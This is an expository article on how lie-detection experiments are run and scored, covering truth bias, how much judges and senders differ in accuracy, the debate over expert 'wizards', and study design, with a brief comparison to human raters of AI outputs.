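# Sender demeanor and judge skill in lie-detection accuracy

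## How lie-detection experiments are run and scored

In psychologists' experiments on lie detection, people judge whether a statement is honest from what the speaker says and how the speaker says it, without a polygraph or any chance to check the facts. Such experiments go back at least to 1941, and researchers keep finding that people are right about 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. But on the same test one person may score 70% and another 40%, and some speakers fool nearly everybody. Some people may be good at spotting lies, but it could also be that some speakers look more or less honest than they are, or that some statements are easier to classify than others. Research since the 1980s has tried to tell these explanations apart, which depends on exactly what the experimenters count.

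### Senders, judges and a known truth

In a lie-detection experiment, a *sender* makes a statement and a *judge*, normally a stranger to the sender, decides whether it is a lie. Much of the literature calls the judge a "receiver". The researcher knows the statement's *veracity* (whether it is honest or a lie), usually because the researcher told the sender when to lie. In the most common version, the researcher films the senders and plays the recordings to the judges, who label each statement a truth or a lie.

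Levine et al. (2021), in a paper on how many senders and judgments such experiments need, describe an unusually large example published by Masip and colleagues in 2020. Fifty people each answered eight short questions about topics such as a favorite vacation destination, a least favorite class or their parents' occupations. Each was supposed to lie in four answers and tell the truth in the other four, in random order. Everybody then judged everybody else, giving 50 × 49 × 8 = 19,600 verdicts. Judges marked any answer they already knew because the sender was a friend, and the researchers excluded those 252 verdicts. Eleven senders got confused about when to lie, so the final share of lies was 51% instead of the intended 50%. Average accuracy was 55%.

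Few experiments cross judges and senders so thoroughly. At the other extreme, each judge interviews one sender and gives one verdict, so every judge scores either 0% or 100%. Levine et al. put about 40% of the studies in one 2017 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in this category. In intermediate designs, a judge hears many statements from one sender, or one statement from each of many senders.

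### What 206 documents add up to

The 54% figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), still the standard reference. It draws on every English-language report the two researchers could find up to late summer 2005, published or not. These 206 documents covered 24,483 judges and 6,651 statements by 4,435 senders. Bond and DePaulo left out studies that trained the judges, gave them any technical aid, or had them judge people they already knew, so the result describes unaided adults judging strangers on the spot.

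A typical study in the collection is small. The median sample had 41.5 judges and 16 senders, and each judge made 16 judgments. The median statement lasted 52 seconds. In about two thirds of the samples, judges could both see and hear the sender. Most judges were college students, and only about one sample in eight offered them a reward for accuracy. Nearly nine samples in ten used equal numbers of truths and lies.

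Judges classified 54% of statements correctly on average, recognizing 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Sound improved their accuracy, which was 50.5%, close to chance, for those who watched silent video, 53% for those who only listened, and 54% for those who had both picture and sound.

Average accuracy in individual samples ranged from 31% to 73%, but half of the averages fell between 50% and 58%, and those far from the middle came from samples with few judgments. In the largest single experiment, which had 10,304 judgments, average accuracy was 54.3%. Bond and DePaulo attribute occasional reports of a 70% detection rate to random variation, which seems the best explanation of this pattern.

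Accuracy can be reported as a percentage or as a standardized difference, *d*, and the two can give different impressions of the same result. Bond and DePaulo found an accuracy of 54%, which looks low, and a *d* of about 0.40, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists have pooled. They computed *d* by dividing the gap between how truthful truths seem and how truthful lies seem by a standard deviation, usually the spread between judges. Judges vary so little that even a small gap produces a fairly large *d*. The percentage is the better measure of how often a juror will be wrong.

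Levine et al. caution that people's poor performance "under conventional experimental conditions" does not mean they are poor lie detectors in general. Bond and DePaulo cite a 2002 study by Park and colleagues, who asked people how they had discovered a lie outside the laboratory. The answers seldom involved the liar's behavior at the time. People had discovered the lies days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence or third parties. The standard experiment removes those sources to isolate what a judge can learn from the sender's words and manner alone.

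### Four numbers from one grid

Most studies report only how often judges were right, but the judges' verdicts contain more information than that. In an invented example, four senders, A to D, each make one true statement and one false one, and four judges label all eight. Each cell below gives a judge's verdict on the sender's true statement, then on the lie, so "true, lie" means the judge got both right.

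| | Sender A | Sender B | Sender C | Sender D | Correct (judge ability) | Called true (judge credulity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | true, true | true, true | true, true | true, true | 4 of 8 (50%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Judge 2 | true, true | true, lie | lie, true | lie, lie | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Judge 3 | true, true | true, lie | lie, lie | lie, lie | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
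| Judge 4 | true, true | lie, lie | lie, true | true, lie | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Correct (sender detectability) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 17 of 32 (53%) | |
| Called true (sender credibility) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | | 19 of 32 (59%) |

*Judge ability* is the percentage of truths and lies that a judge classifies correctly, counted along that judge's row. *Sender detectability*, also known as transparency, is the percentage of judgments about a sender that are correct, counted down that sender's column. The percentage of "true" verdicts, regardless of whether the sender was lying, is *judge credulity* along a row and *sender credibility* down a column.

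Judges can differ in credulity but have the same ability. Judge 1 believes everything and scores 50%, the same as Judges 2 and 4, who believe half of what they hear. Similarly, senders can be equally credible but differ in detectability. Judges believe B and C equally often, four times out of eight, but they are mostly right about B and mostly wrong about C, because C looks honest when lying and dishonest when telling the truth (usually called a *mismatched* sender). Everyone believes A every time, so A is a very successful liar, but the judges are still right about A exactly half the time because half of what A says is true.

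In this grid, accuracy varies more between senders (the columns) than between judges (the rows). The numbers are invented, but real accuracy data show the same pattern. An experimenter who reports only the average for judges leaves out the differences between senders.

### Truth bias

The invented judges said "true" 59% of the time although only half of the statements were true. Real judges also show this *truth bias*, the tendency to call more statements true than false. Bond and DePaulo put it at about 56% "true" verdicts when half of the statements are lies. The bias explains why judges correctly classify 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because a person who says "true" more readily will catch more of the truths and miss more of the lies, even with the same ability to tell them apart. Across samples, the percentage of "true" verdicts had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation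 of −0.008). Bond and DePaulo point out that part of the 56% may come from senders' success in looking honest. They also suspect that people believe more of what they hear in daily life than in the laboratory, since nobody in daily life makes them judge each statement as a truth or a lie.

Truth bias is harmless to the average only as long as truths and lies are equally common. If judges keep their habits, expected accuracy is

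accuracy = (share of truths × 61%) + (share of lies × 47%)

which gives 54% for an even split, nearly 60% when nine statements in ten are true, and 48% when nine in ten are lies. Judge 1, with no discernment whatever, would score 90% on a test with nine truths in ten. Researchers call the underlying difference between truths and lies the *veracity effect*. Levine, on his website, credits the idea to Hee Sun Park, who had it as a master's student, and draws the lesson that conclusions about accuracy do not carry over from one mix of truths and lies to another. The formula does assume that judges stay equally suspicious whatever the mix. People who expect to hear lies may well become warier, so the formula is a rough guide to settings where lying is common.

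### Is percent correct the right score?

Some methodologists would rather drop it. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, warn that the usual analyses of accuracy may confuse a judge's leaning toward one answer with the judge's sensitivity to the difference between lies and truths. They recommend signal detection theory, a method for separating the two. It assumes that each statement leaves the judge with an impression of honesty, stronger or weaker, and that the judge says "true" whenever the impression passes some cutoff. Where the cutoff lies is the bias. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression that truths make and the average impression that lies make, measured in standard deviations:

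*d′* = z(share of truths called true) − z(share of lies called true)

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Bond and DePaulo's judges called about 61% of truths true and about 52% of lies. The corresponding points are 0.29 and 0.06, so *d′* is about 0.23, which means that the two bell curves overlap almost entirely. (Averaging sample by sample, Bond and DePaulo got 0.24.)

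The choice between percent correct and *d′* seems to matter little for measuring accuracy. Bond and DePaulo found that the two measures rank the samples almost identically, with a correlation of 0.988. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of fourteen experiments with 32,776 judgments, also reports a nearly perfect correlation between them. In that reanalysis the measures of *bias* did not agree, so a finding that one group of judges is more trusting than another may depend on how the researchers computed bias. When there are equal numbers of truths and lies, percent correct is adequate for measuring judges' ability and senders' detectability, and it is easy to understand.

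### Skill and luck on a short test

A bigger trouble with percent correct is that a judge's score on sixteen statements is largely luck. Levine et al. compare the task to a true/false exam: no teacher would grade a student on one question, because a student who knows nothing gets it right half the time. More questions help, though slowly. If every judgment has the same probability *p* of being correct and the judgments are independent (a simplification, since some statements are easier than others), then chance alone spreads the scores on a test of *n* statements with a standard deviation of

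√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

If all judges in a study are equally skilled, each with a 54% chance of judging a statement correctly (*p* = 0.54), the standard deviation of their scores on the typical 16 statements (*n* = 16) is 12.5 percentage points. About a third of them will score below 42% or above 66%. Each has about a 7% chance of getting twelve or more right, a score of at least 75%, so an ordinary study with 41 judges should produce around three apparent experts who are no more skilled than the others. Most of them would score closer to 54% on a second test. Quadrupling the test to 64 statements only halves the standard deviation, to about 6 points.

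Chance affects the senders' scores less than the judges'. In a typical study, each judge's score is based on 16 judgments, while each sender's score is based on about 41, one from every judge. By the same formula, chance spreads the senders' scores by about 8 points and the judges' scores by 12.5. The raw scores therefore exaggerate the differences between judges more than those between senders, and a fair comparison of the two has to remove the effect of chance first.

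### Why the question now arises for AI

People now also judge statements made by machines. Companies that develop language models, the systems behind chatbots, employ *raters* to evaluate the models' outputs, often by reading two answers to the same question and picking the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use these ratings to train the model. They typically fit a second model to predict which answers raters will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. A rater who cannot check the facts is in much the same position as a judge in the experiments, with the AI system as sender. The rater can go only by the answer's content and its *presentation*, meaning its tone, fluency, warmth and expressed certainty. The parallel is not exact, because a model can produce a falsehood without anything like an intention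 to deceive, and raters usually answer a broader question than "is this true?". But a rater's preference, like a verdict of "true" in the grid, reflects how a statement struck the person judging it, and the developer must check separately whether the statement was correct.

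## How much judges and senders really differ

In their second meta-analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo estimated how much people would differ if every test were long enough for luck to even out. They estimated that judges would hardly differ in ability, while senders would differ a good deal, most of all in how honest they seem. Later, larger data sets also show that judges vary much less in accuracy than senders do. Bond and DePaulo's figure for the spread among judges, under one percentage point, is less reliable, because their method can give an estimate below one point when the real spread is three.

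### Extrapolating to an endless test

The meta-analysis drew on 142 documents, with 19,801 judges and 2,945 senders. For each group of judges, Bond and DePaulo took the standard deviation of the judges' accuracy scores, *s*, and the number of judgments behind each score, *n*. Across all the groups they then fitted the equation

*s* = *a* + *b*/√*n*

The term *b*/√*n* represents luck. On an infinitely long test it would be zero, leaving only *a*, the real spread between people. Bond and DePaulo call *a* the *measurement-corrected standard deviation*.

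The estimates for judge ability are *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 45.75. On a typical test of 16 statements, the equation gives a spread of 0.80 + 45.75/4 = 12.24 percentage points. Luck alone would spread the scores of equally skilled judges by 12.46 points, so real judges' scores vary no more than they would if every judge had the same skill.

Bond and DePaulo fitted the same kind of equation to the other three scores. For a sender, *n* is the number of judgments made about that sender. The corrected standard deviations were 0.80 points for judge ability, 5.13 for judge credulity, 5.49 for sender detectability and 11.58 for sender credibility. Judges differ more in how readily they believe senders than in how well they tell lies from truths, and the largest differences are in how believable senders are.

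They also estimated the effect of actual veracity. Judges call about 61% of truths true and about 52% of lies, a gap of nearly 9 points. With equal numbers of truths and lies, each group is 4.44 points from the midpoint, so the standard deviation due to veracity is 4.44 points. The standard deviation of sender credibility is 2.6 times as large. On these figures, whether a judge believes a statement depends more on who makes it than on whether it is true. A liar whose credibility is one standard deviation above average would be believed about 64% of the time, more often than the average truth-teller. An honest sender one standard deviation below average would be believed about 49% of the time, less often than the average liar.

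### The trouble with a straight line

The equation treats luck and real differences as if their standard deviations added up. In fact their *variances* (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. If the judges' real abilities have a standard deviation of *τ*, the spread on a test of *n* statements is

*s* = √( *τ*² + *c*²/*n* )

where *c*/√*n* is the part due to luck. When luck is much larger than *τ*, adding *τ*² under the root makes very little difference. Suppose that judges really do differ by 3 points around an average of 54%:

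| Statements per judge | Spread from luck alone | Spread from luck plus a real 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| 16 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 7.7 |

The real differences barely show in any row. Extending a straight line through the top and bottom rows to an infinitely long test gives a spread of about 0.85 points, when the true spread is 3. That estimate is very close to Bond and DePaulo's 0.80, so their result is compatible with a real spread of around 3 points. With a spread that large, about one judge in six would have a long-run accuracy above 57%. A test would need about 276 statements for the spread due to luck to fall to 3 points, and the median test in their earlier meta-analysis had 16.

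The same flaw affects the estimates for senders, where its size can be roughly calculated. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, used the 2008 equations to predict the spreads for a study in which 117 judges classified 18 recordings. The predicted spread in sender detectability was 9.84 points. Luck accounts for about 4.6 points when 117 people judge each sender, and subtracting variances leaves √(9.84² − 4.6²), or about 8.7 points, well above the 5.49 that Bond and DePaulo reported. The same subtraction raises the estimated spread in sender credibility from 11.58 to about 12.9 and leaves the spread in judge credulity at 5.1. It can't be done for judge ability, because the predicted spread of 11.57 points on 18 statements is smaller than the 11.75 that coin tosses would produce.

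But treating verdicts as coin tosses overstates the luck in a judge's score. When everyone judges the same statements, scores vary less by chance if some statements are easy and others hard than if every statement has the same 54% success rate. (If everyone got the same half right and the same half wrong, luck would play no part and all the scores would be identical.) If judges are right 74% of the time on eight easy statements and 34% of the time on eight hard ones, the average is still 54%, but luck spreads the scores by 11.4 points instead of 12.5. An observed spread of 12.24 would then leave room for real differences of about 4.4 points. Bond and DePaulo's equation partly allows for this, because they estimated *b* from the data rather than fixing it at the coin-toss value of 49.8. Still, a spread no wider than coin tosses would produce is weaker evidence of equal skill than it seems.

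### The reply and its reliabilities

In 2008, Pigott and Wu published a comment on the methodological problems of pooling standard deviations in this way, and Bond and DePaulo wrote a short reply. Law and colleagues quote estimates from that exchange that do not depend on extending a line across studies. These estimates are *reliability* coefficients, which give the share of the variance in a set of scores that reflects real differences between people. A reliability of 0 means the variance is all luck, and 1 means none of it is.

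The coefficients are .13 for judge ability, .43 for judge credulity, .67 for sender detectability and .75 for sender credibility. Bond and DePaulo first printed .07, .30, .58 and .91, respectively, but those figures do not follow from the means in the original article, so the ones given here are a better guide. Both sets rank the four in the same order, with ability lowest and credibility highest. The Spearman-Brown coefficient, a related measure, is .22 for ability and between .70 and .81 for the other three. Psychologists usually want at least .70 before they trust a test to rank people.

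The real standard deviation of judges' ability equals the observed one multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. If the reliability of .13 holds for a typical test of 16 statements, the real standard deviation is 12.24 × √.13, or about 4.4 points, more than five times the 0.80 from the fitted line. This is an upper-end figure, since a small error in such a low reliability changes the result a lot, but it shows how imprecisely short tests measure the spread in ability.

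Comparing the reliabilities of judges and senders directly also flatters the senders a little, because a sender's score usually rests on more judgments. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its reliability becomes

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If judges made about 41 judgments each instead of 16, as many as a typical sender receives, their reliability would rise from .13 to about .28, still far below the senders' .67.

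Law and colleagues also collected their own data by playing 12 recordings of German speakers, seven lies and five truths, to 123 Australian students who did not speak fluent German. Some recordings had only sound, some only picture and some both. They chose such students because they suspected that the sender's words might hide any talent for reading voices and faces. The students' scores had a standard deviation of 14.7 points, compared with the 14 points the 2008 equation predicted, and a reliability of .15. Average accuracy was 45%, significantly worse than guessing.

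In a second study, 117 native German speakers judged 18 recordings and averaged 56% correct. Their scores had a spread of 10.6 points and a reliability of .03. Individual scores ranged from 33% to 83%, but nearly all of that variation was luck, so a high score was little evidence of expertise. The reliabilities imply a real spread in skill of 5.7 points in the first study and 1.8 in the second. With tests this short, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

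For senders, both studies found reliabilities of .94 or higher. Much of that comes from having more than a hundred verdicts on each recording, but with only as many judges per recording as there were recordings, the Spearman-Brown formula still gives about .60 in the first study and .83 in the second. The German-speaking judges' verdicts spread the recordings by 23.4 points in detectability, more than twice what the 2008 equation predicted. Law and colleagues describe this spread as differences between senders, but it also includes differences between statements, because the same ten people made all the recordings and most recordings came from someone who only lied or only told the truth.

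### Why truths and lies give opposite scores

Law and colleagues cite another result from Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis as evidence against individual skill. If some judges were better than others, those who recognize more truths should also catch more lies. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−.09).

This is less damaging to the idea of skill than it sounds. Credulity raises a judge's score on truths and lowers it on lies, so it pushes the two scores in opposite directions. With equal numbers of truths and lies,

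truths recognized = ability + credulity − 50
lies recognized = ability − credulity + 50

all in percent. If ability and credulity are unrelated, the covariance of the two scores (a measure of how far they move together) equals the variance in ability minus the variance in credulity. Taking Bond and DePaulo's corrected figures, that is 0.80² − 5.13², or about −26. On a test with eight truths and eight lies, luck dilutes this into a correlation of about −.08, almost exactly what they found. But a real spread in ability of 3 points would give −.05, which is hardly different. The negative correlation confirms that judges differ more in credulity than in ability. It cannot settle whether the differences in ability are one point or three.

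In their own studies, Law and colleagues found a correlation of .18 with the foreign-language recordings and −.14 with the native speakers. They regard the positive correlation as probably spurious, which seems right given that each judge assessed only five truths and seven lies.

### What longer tests find

Luck accounts for little of the difference in accuracy between judges if each one judges enough statements. The experiment by Masip and colleagues, in which fifty people judged one another's answers, comes closest to this. After exclusions, it has 19,348 judgments, about 387 by each judge and 387 about each sender. Levine et al. reanalyzed the data and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across judges and 8 across senders.

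Judges and senders have the same number of judgments each here, so chance alone would produce a spread of about 2.5 points in both groups. Subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance leaves a real spread of roughly 1.6 points between judges and 7.6 between senders. The published spreads are rounded to whole points, so the real spread between judges could be anywhere from zero to about 2.4 points.

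The rate of "true" verdicts, however, varied about as much across judges (a spread of 9 points) as across senders (8 points). On average, the judges called 63% of the answers true. In the 2008 meta-analysis, sender credibility varied more than twice as much as judge credulity. Levine et al. say their data do not replicate that result.

| | Bond and DePaulo, fitted line | Same equations, subtracting variances | Masip and colleagues, observed | Masip and colleagues, luck removed |
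|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ability | 0.8 | none detectable | 3 | about 1.6 |
| Judge credulity | 5.1 | 5.1 | 9 | 8.7 |
| Sender detectability | 5.5 | 8.7 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Sender credibility | 11.6 | 12.9 | 8 | 7.6 |

*All figures are standard deviations in percentage points. The subtraction assumes 18 statements per judge and 117 judges per sender, with luck at its coin-toss value.*

One possible reason for the disagreement about credibility is that Masip and colleagues averaged each sender's score over eight answers, four of them lies, which evens out the oddities of single answers. When a sender makes only one or two statements, one that happens to sound implausible makes the sender look less credible, which widens the spread between senders. The topics may matter too. People describing a favorite vacation probably reveal less, and have less reason to look nervous, than people denying a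 misdeed. The study also used only fifty people from one group, some of them friends, so a few unusually suspicious or trusting people could change the figure for judges.

A still larger analysis supports the finding about ability. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, divided the variation in more than 45,000 judgments among judges, senders and individual statements. The judge accounted for 12% of the variation in whether a verdict was "lie" or "truth", but for less than 0.01% of the variation in whether it was correct. If that percentage refers to single right-or-wrong verdicts, it corresponds to a spread in ability of about half a point at most. (They were much less sure that accuracy depends on the sender as a person, as opposed to the particular statement, and the sender figures above cannot separate the two.)

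Another way to look for stable skill is to test the same people twice. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students judged video clips in two sessions a week apart. When adults gave true or invented accounts, the students' scores in the two sessions were not significantly correlated. When children answered yes-or-no questions about a transgression, however, the students' performance was highly reliable, even though they found those lies hard to detect too. So the conclusion that judges barely differ applies to the usual study material, in which adults give an account to strangers, and may not extend to every kind of lie.

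Given these results, the real spread in judges' accuracy is probably between zero and about 3 points. Estimates higher than that come from tests of 12 to 18 statements, and the two large data sets point to the lower half of the range. For senders, both the corrected 2008 figure and the Masip data suggest a spread of about 8 points. Levine et al. repeat the claim that senders vary about seven times as much as judges, which is 5.49 divided by 0.80. This ratio is unreliable because its denominator is small and uncertain. With a sender spread of 8 points, the ratio would be about five if the judge spread were 1.6 points and about three if it were 3 points. In either case, a judge's score on a new test depends much more on which senders are in it than on who the judge is, so a high score in one experiment is weak evidence of expertise until the judge repeats it with other senders.

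### How many senders an experiment needs

Researchers usually recruit many judges and few senders because judges can watch recordings as a group, while each sender needs an individual session, sometimes an hour long, and someone has to edit the recordings. If senders vary more than judges, researchers should put more of their effort into recruiting senders.

Levine et al. tested how much it matters by running small imaginary experiments on the Masip data. The computer picked some judges and some senders at random, took one verdict from each judge about each sender, and computed the average accuracy. It did this 20,000 times for each combination. The average hardly moved from 55% whatever the combination, but single experiments strayed from it by very different amounts:

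| Total judgments | Smaller group × larger group | Spread of results with few senders, many judges | Spread of results with many senders, few judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 × 500 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 2 × 250 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 5 × 100 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 20 × 25 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 × 1,000 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 20 × 50 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

*Spreads are standard deviations of average accuracy, in percentage points.*

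With a single sender, doubling the judges from 500 to 1,000 reduces the spread only from 6.2 points to 6.0. More judges measure that one sender more precisely, but the sender may be unusually easy or hard to read. Dividing 1,000 judgments among 20 senders and 50 judges reduces the spread to about 2 points.

The simulations probably understate the risk of using only one sender. In half of the runs, the computer chose the judges first and then drew senders separately for each judge, which blurs the differences between senders, as Levine et al. acknowledge. A real experiment with one sender from this group and very many judges should be off by nearly the full 8 points that separate the senders. The larger simulated experiments had to reuse the same fifty people, so they cannot show how much a new group would differ.

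Levine et al. recommend at least 500 judgments, and at least 20 senders if there are 50 judges. In their simulations, this kept average accuracy between 45% and 65%. They consider fewer than 200 judgments clearly inadequate. A study at the medians of the 2006 meta-analysis, with about 41 judges and 16 senders, collects about 660 judgments, which meets the recommendation for judgments, but it has slightly too few senders. An experiment within the 45% to 65% range could still report 62% accuracy when the true figure is 55%, so researchers who want to show that a technique improves accuracy by a few points need considerably more judgments and senders.

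They also advise against having each judge make only one judgment, and say that results from such designs don't stabilize even with 1,000 judges. That holds for their simulations, in which one judgment per judge meant that everyone judged the same sender. It is too strong for the common design in which each judge interviews a different sender, where the average of 1,000 verdicts would have a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points. The usual problem with that design is too few interviews. With 50, chance alone moves the average by about 7 points, so a result of 62% or 48% would be unremarkable.

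The advice is different for truth bias because, in this data set, judges differed slightly more in how often they answered "true" than senders did in how often they were believed. The simulated truth-bias averages also depended more on the number of judges than on the number of senders. An experimenter who wants to measure both truth bias and accuracy therefore has good reason to include many judges and many senders.

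## Whether some people are skilled lie detectors

A small spread in ability means most people are about equally bad at catching lies, but a few could still be very good. If one judge in 400 classified 85% of statements correctly and everyone else 54%, the standard deviation of ability would be only about 1.5 points, which is consistent with the large data sets. A study with fifty judges would probably include no such person. Some psychologists believe these rare experts exist and have tried to find them.

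### The case for rare experts

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan ran the best-known search for skilled lie detectors. In 1991 they showed 509 people a videotape of ten speakers who were either lying or telling the truth about their feelings. The viewers included police investigators, court judges, psychiatrists, students and 34 US Secret Service agents. The agents averaged 64% correct. No other group reached 58%, and the students averaged 53%. In 1999, with Mark Frank, they reported good scores from a few more groups, including some law-enforcement officers and clinical psychologists.

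Luck among the judges can't explain the agents' result. If 34 people with 54% accuracy each judge ten statements, their average should fall within about 5 points of 54% in 95% of such tests. But all the agents watched the same ten senders, so an average ten points higher means that each agent typically got about one more sender right. A shared habit, such as watching for one particular expression, could explain that difference if it happened to suit one or two people on the tape. The agents were better at judging this tape, but they would have to be tested on other tapes to show whether they are better at judging liars in general.

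O'Sullivan and Ekman later used three tests, and in a 2004 chapter they reported 29 "wizards" of deception detection among some 12,000 professionals. They attribute this skill to experience with particular kinds of lie. Bower reports in *Lie defectives*, a *Science News* article on the 2008 meta-analysis, that they found a minority of psychotherapists quickly recognize lies about feelings, while perceptive police officers recognize suspects' lies about crimes. On their view, a meta-analysis of all kinds of judges will miss the skill, because most studies ask students to judge trivial lies. O'Sullivan told Bower that people differ significantly in accuracy "if you pick your subjects appropriately".

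### How many wizards luck would produce

On a ten-item test, a judge with 54% accuracy has about a 9% chance of getting at least eight right, so a researcher who tests thousands of people will find hundreds who score that high by luck. Bond and Uysal (2007), in *On lie detection "Wizards"*, argued that chance can explain the scores of all 29 wizards.

Whether luck can explain the 29 wizards depends on how many people took all three tests and how O'Sullivan and Ekman selected them. They invited people to take the full set based on a self-reported test score. In Bond and Uysal's preferred analysis, which accounts for this preselection, luck would produce 29 wizards if as few as 114 of the 12,000 professionals completed all three tests.

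A rough calculation gives a similar number. Suppose a wizard is anyone who scores 80% on the first test and on at least one of the other two. A judge with 54% accuracy who has passed the first test has a 17% chance of passing at least one of the others, so about 170 such judges would produce 29 wizards. If the tests are slightly easier and the usual accuracy is 58%, the chance rises to 26% and about 114 such judges are enough.

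O'Sullivan replied in the same issue that Bond and Uysal had misrepresented how she and Ekman identified their experts, had ignored one class of them, and had confused a theoretical model of chance with the distribution of real scores. The last point has some merit, since real tests mix easy and hard items. With five senders whom people judge correctly 74% of the time and five whom they judge correctly 34% of the time, the chance of scoring at least 80% by luck falls from 9% to 7%, which is too small a drop to establish that the wizards were skilled rather than lucky.

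Even if wizards exist at the rate O'Sullivan and Ekman reported, a single high score isn't enough to identify one. The table shows how many people would score at least eight out of ten on every test they take if, out of 12,000 people, 29 had 85% accuracy and the rest had 54%.

| Ten-item tests passed | Ordinary judges who pass | Wizards who pass | Chance that someone who passed is a wizard |
|---|---|---|---|
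| One | 1,064 | 24 | 2% |
| Two | 95 | 20 | 17% |
| Three | 8 | 16 | 66% |

*These figures are illustrative and treat all items as equally difficult.*

High scores on three tests are just about enough to make unusual skill a likelier explanation than luck, if everyone takes all three tests and the researcher records the scores. The evidence is much weaker if people report their own scores or can choose whether to take the follow-up tests.

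In 2008 the argument turned to conduct when Charles Bond, coauthor of both meta-analyses and of the wizard critique, objected to two of the San Francisco group's publications, suggesting incompetence in one case and suppression of data in the other. *Scoring and reporting*, the group's response that year, calls his claims a "tortured re-interpretation" of an unpublished manuscript that he had kept for more than a decade and cited without permission. A supervised retest of the wizards with new senders would have been more useful than either paper.

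In *Deception Detection Expertise*, the psychologist Gary Bond (2008) retested his own candidates. He filmed statements by paroled felons and showed them to students and law-enforcement personnel. He aimed to find experts, assess them twice with four tests, and track their eye movements as they judged. Two people qualified as experts, both Native American women who worked as correctional officers for the Bureau of Indian Affairs. They were over 80% accurate in the first assessment and about 90% in the second.

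The two officers' results are the best evidence for individual skill, because luck in the first assessment would not have carried over to the second. However, they come from only two people, and all the senders were parolees, whom correctional officers deal with every day. The officers may have been good at judging parolees but average with everyone else, which would fit O'Sullivan's idea of specialized expertise.

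### What the highest scores show

If skilled lie detectors were at all common, the best judge in a typical study should do better than the top score expected from luck alone. Across 93 samples, Bond and DePaulo found that the highest individual score averaged 75.70%, compared with the 76.44% expected if all judges were equally skilled.

Among 20 equally skilled judges who each classify 16 statements, luck alone should put the top score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 54% and a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, that is about 77% (54 + 1.87 × 12.5).

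The comparison is evidence against large differences in skill, but it isn't very sensitive to small ones. If real ability varied by 3 points, the expected top score would rise by only about 0.7 points, and chance moves an average of 93 top scores by about the same amount. Real differences should have raised the observed average above the no-skill prediction, but it was 0.74 points below. This favors a spread of less than 3 points but doesn't rule out a 3-point spread. The comparison also doesn't rule out experts as rare as one in several hundred people, because most of the 93 samples would include none.

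The correlation of −.09 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths can't exclude such experts either, because it mainly reflects differences in credulity.

### Police officers and serious lies

O'Sullivan's objection about students and trivial lies can be tested more directly, because some studies included professionals and motivated liars. Bower notes that in a substantial minority of the samples in the 2008 meta-analysis, the judges had real experience of lie detection and were making judgments relevant to their work. Experienced judges were no more accurate than inexperienced ones. Judges were also no more accurate about highly motivated liars, such as crime suspects, than about students who pretended to have stolen money.

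Law and colleagues report that the meta-analysis found no evidence of individual differences in judges' ability to detect lies. This was true whether or not the judges were experienced, the senders had a reason to succeed, the two interacted during the lie, the senders had time to prepare, or the judges had seen how the sender normally behaved.

Aamodt and Custer reached a similar conclusion in 2006 from 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Age, education, gender and experience were not significantly related to accuracy, and police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students and other citizens. There were too few studies of personality to pool. Aamodt and Custer acknowledged that the tasks might be responsible for these results, since people outside the laboratory often notice that a story makes no sense or contradicts what somebody else said, and most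 of the experiments gave participants no chance to do this.

These results refute the general claim that experience makes people good lie detectors. They are weaker evidence against O'Sullivan's narrower claim, which applies only when a perceptive judge assesses a suitable kind of lie. An average over all professionals can hide a perceptive minority, and a police officer judging whether a student is lying about their views on capital punishment isn't using police experience.

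O'Sullivan told Bower that she and her colleagues had a new study, then under review, in which experienced officers recognized high-stakes lies by real suspects far more often than low-stakes lies by students. The senders differed as well as the stakes, and some suspects may be easy for anybody to read. Laypeople would therefore need to judge the same recordings before the result could be attributed to police skill. Law and colleagues similarly suggest that the high scores in some earlier studies came from senders who were easy to detect. Their own judges were students and members of the public, and they recommend repeating the work with police and defense personnel.

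### Traits and knowledge that might make a better judge

If some people are better at detecting lies, their skill should correlate with other measurable traits. Law and colleagues gave many other tests to the Australian students who judged their German recordings. Two measured how well the students recognized emotions in faces. Three measured hearing, for example by having the students pick out words while another voice was speaking. The rest covered intelligence, empathy and personality, including narcissism and psychopathic traits.

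The only correlations they single out were negative. Students who did better on one of the face tests were slightly worse at judging lies (−.19 overall, −.25 for recordings with picture and sound). With so many correlations tested, a few like these are likely to occur by chance, and neither was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

But the study could hardly have found a relationship if there was one. An unreliable score can't correlate strongly with anything. The highest correlation that two tests can show on average, even if the underlying abilities are identical, is

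√(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

which comes to √(.15 × .64), or .31, for the lie test and that face test. A true correlation of .5 would appear as about .15, and with 123 students a correlation has to reach about .18 to be significant. The German sample was even less informative, because only 46 of its 117 members took any other tests. So Law and colleagues' results are good evidence that a short lie test doesn't identify skilled people, but poor evidence about what skilled people would be like.

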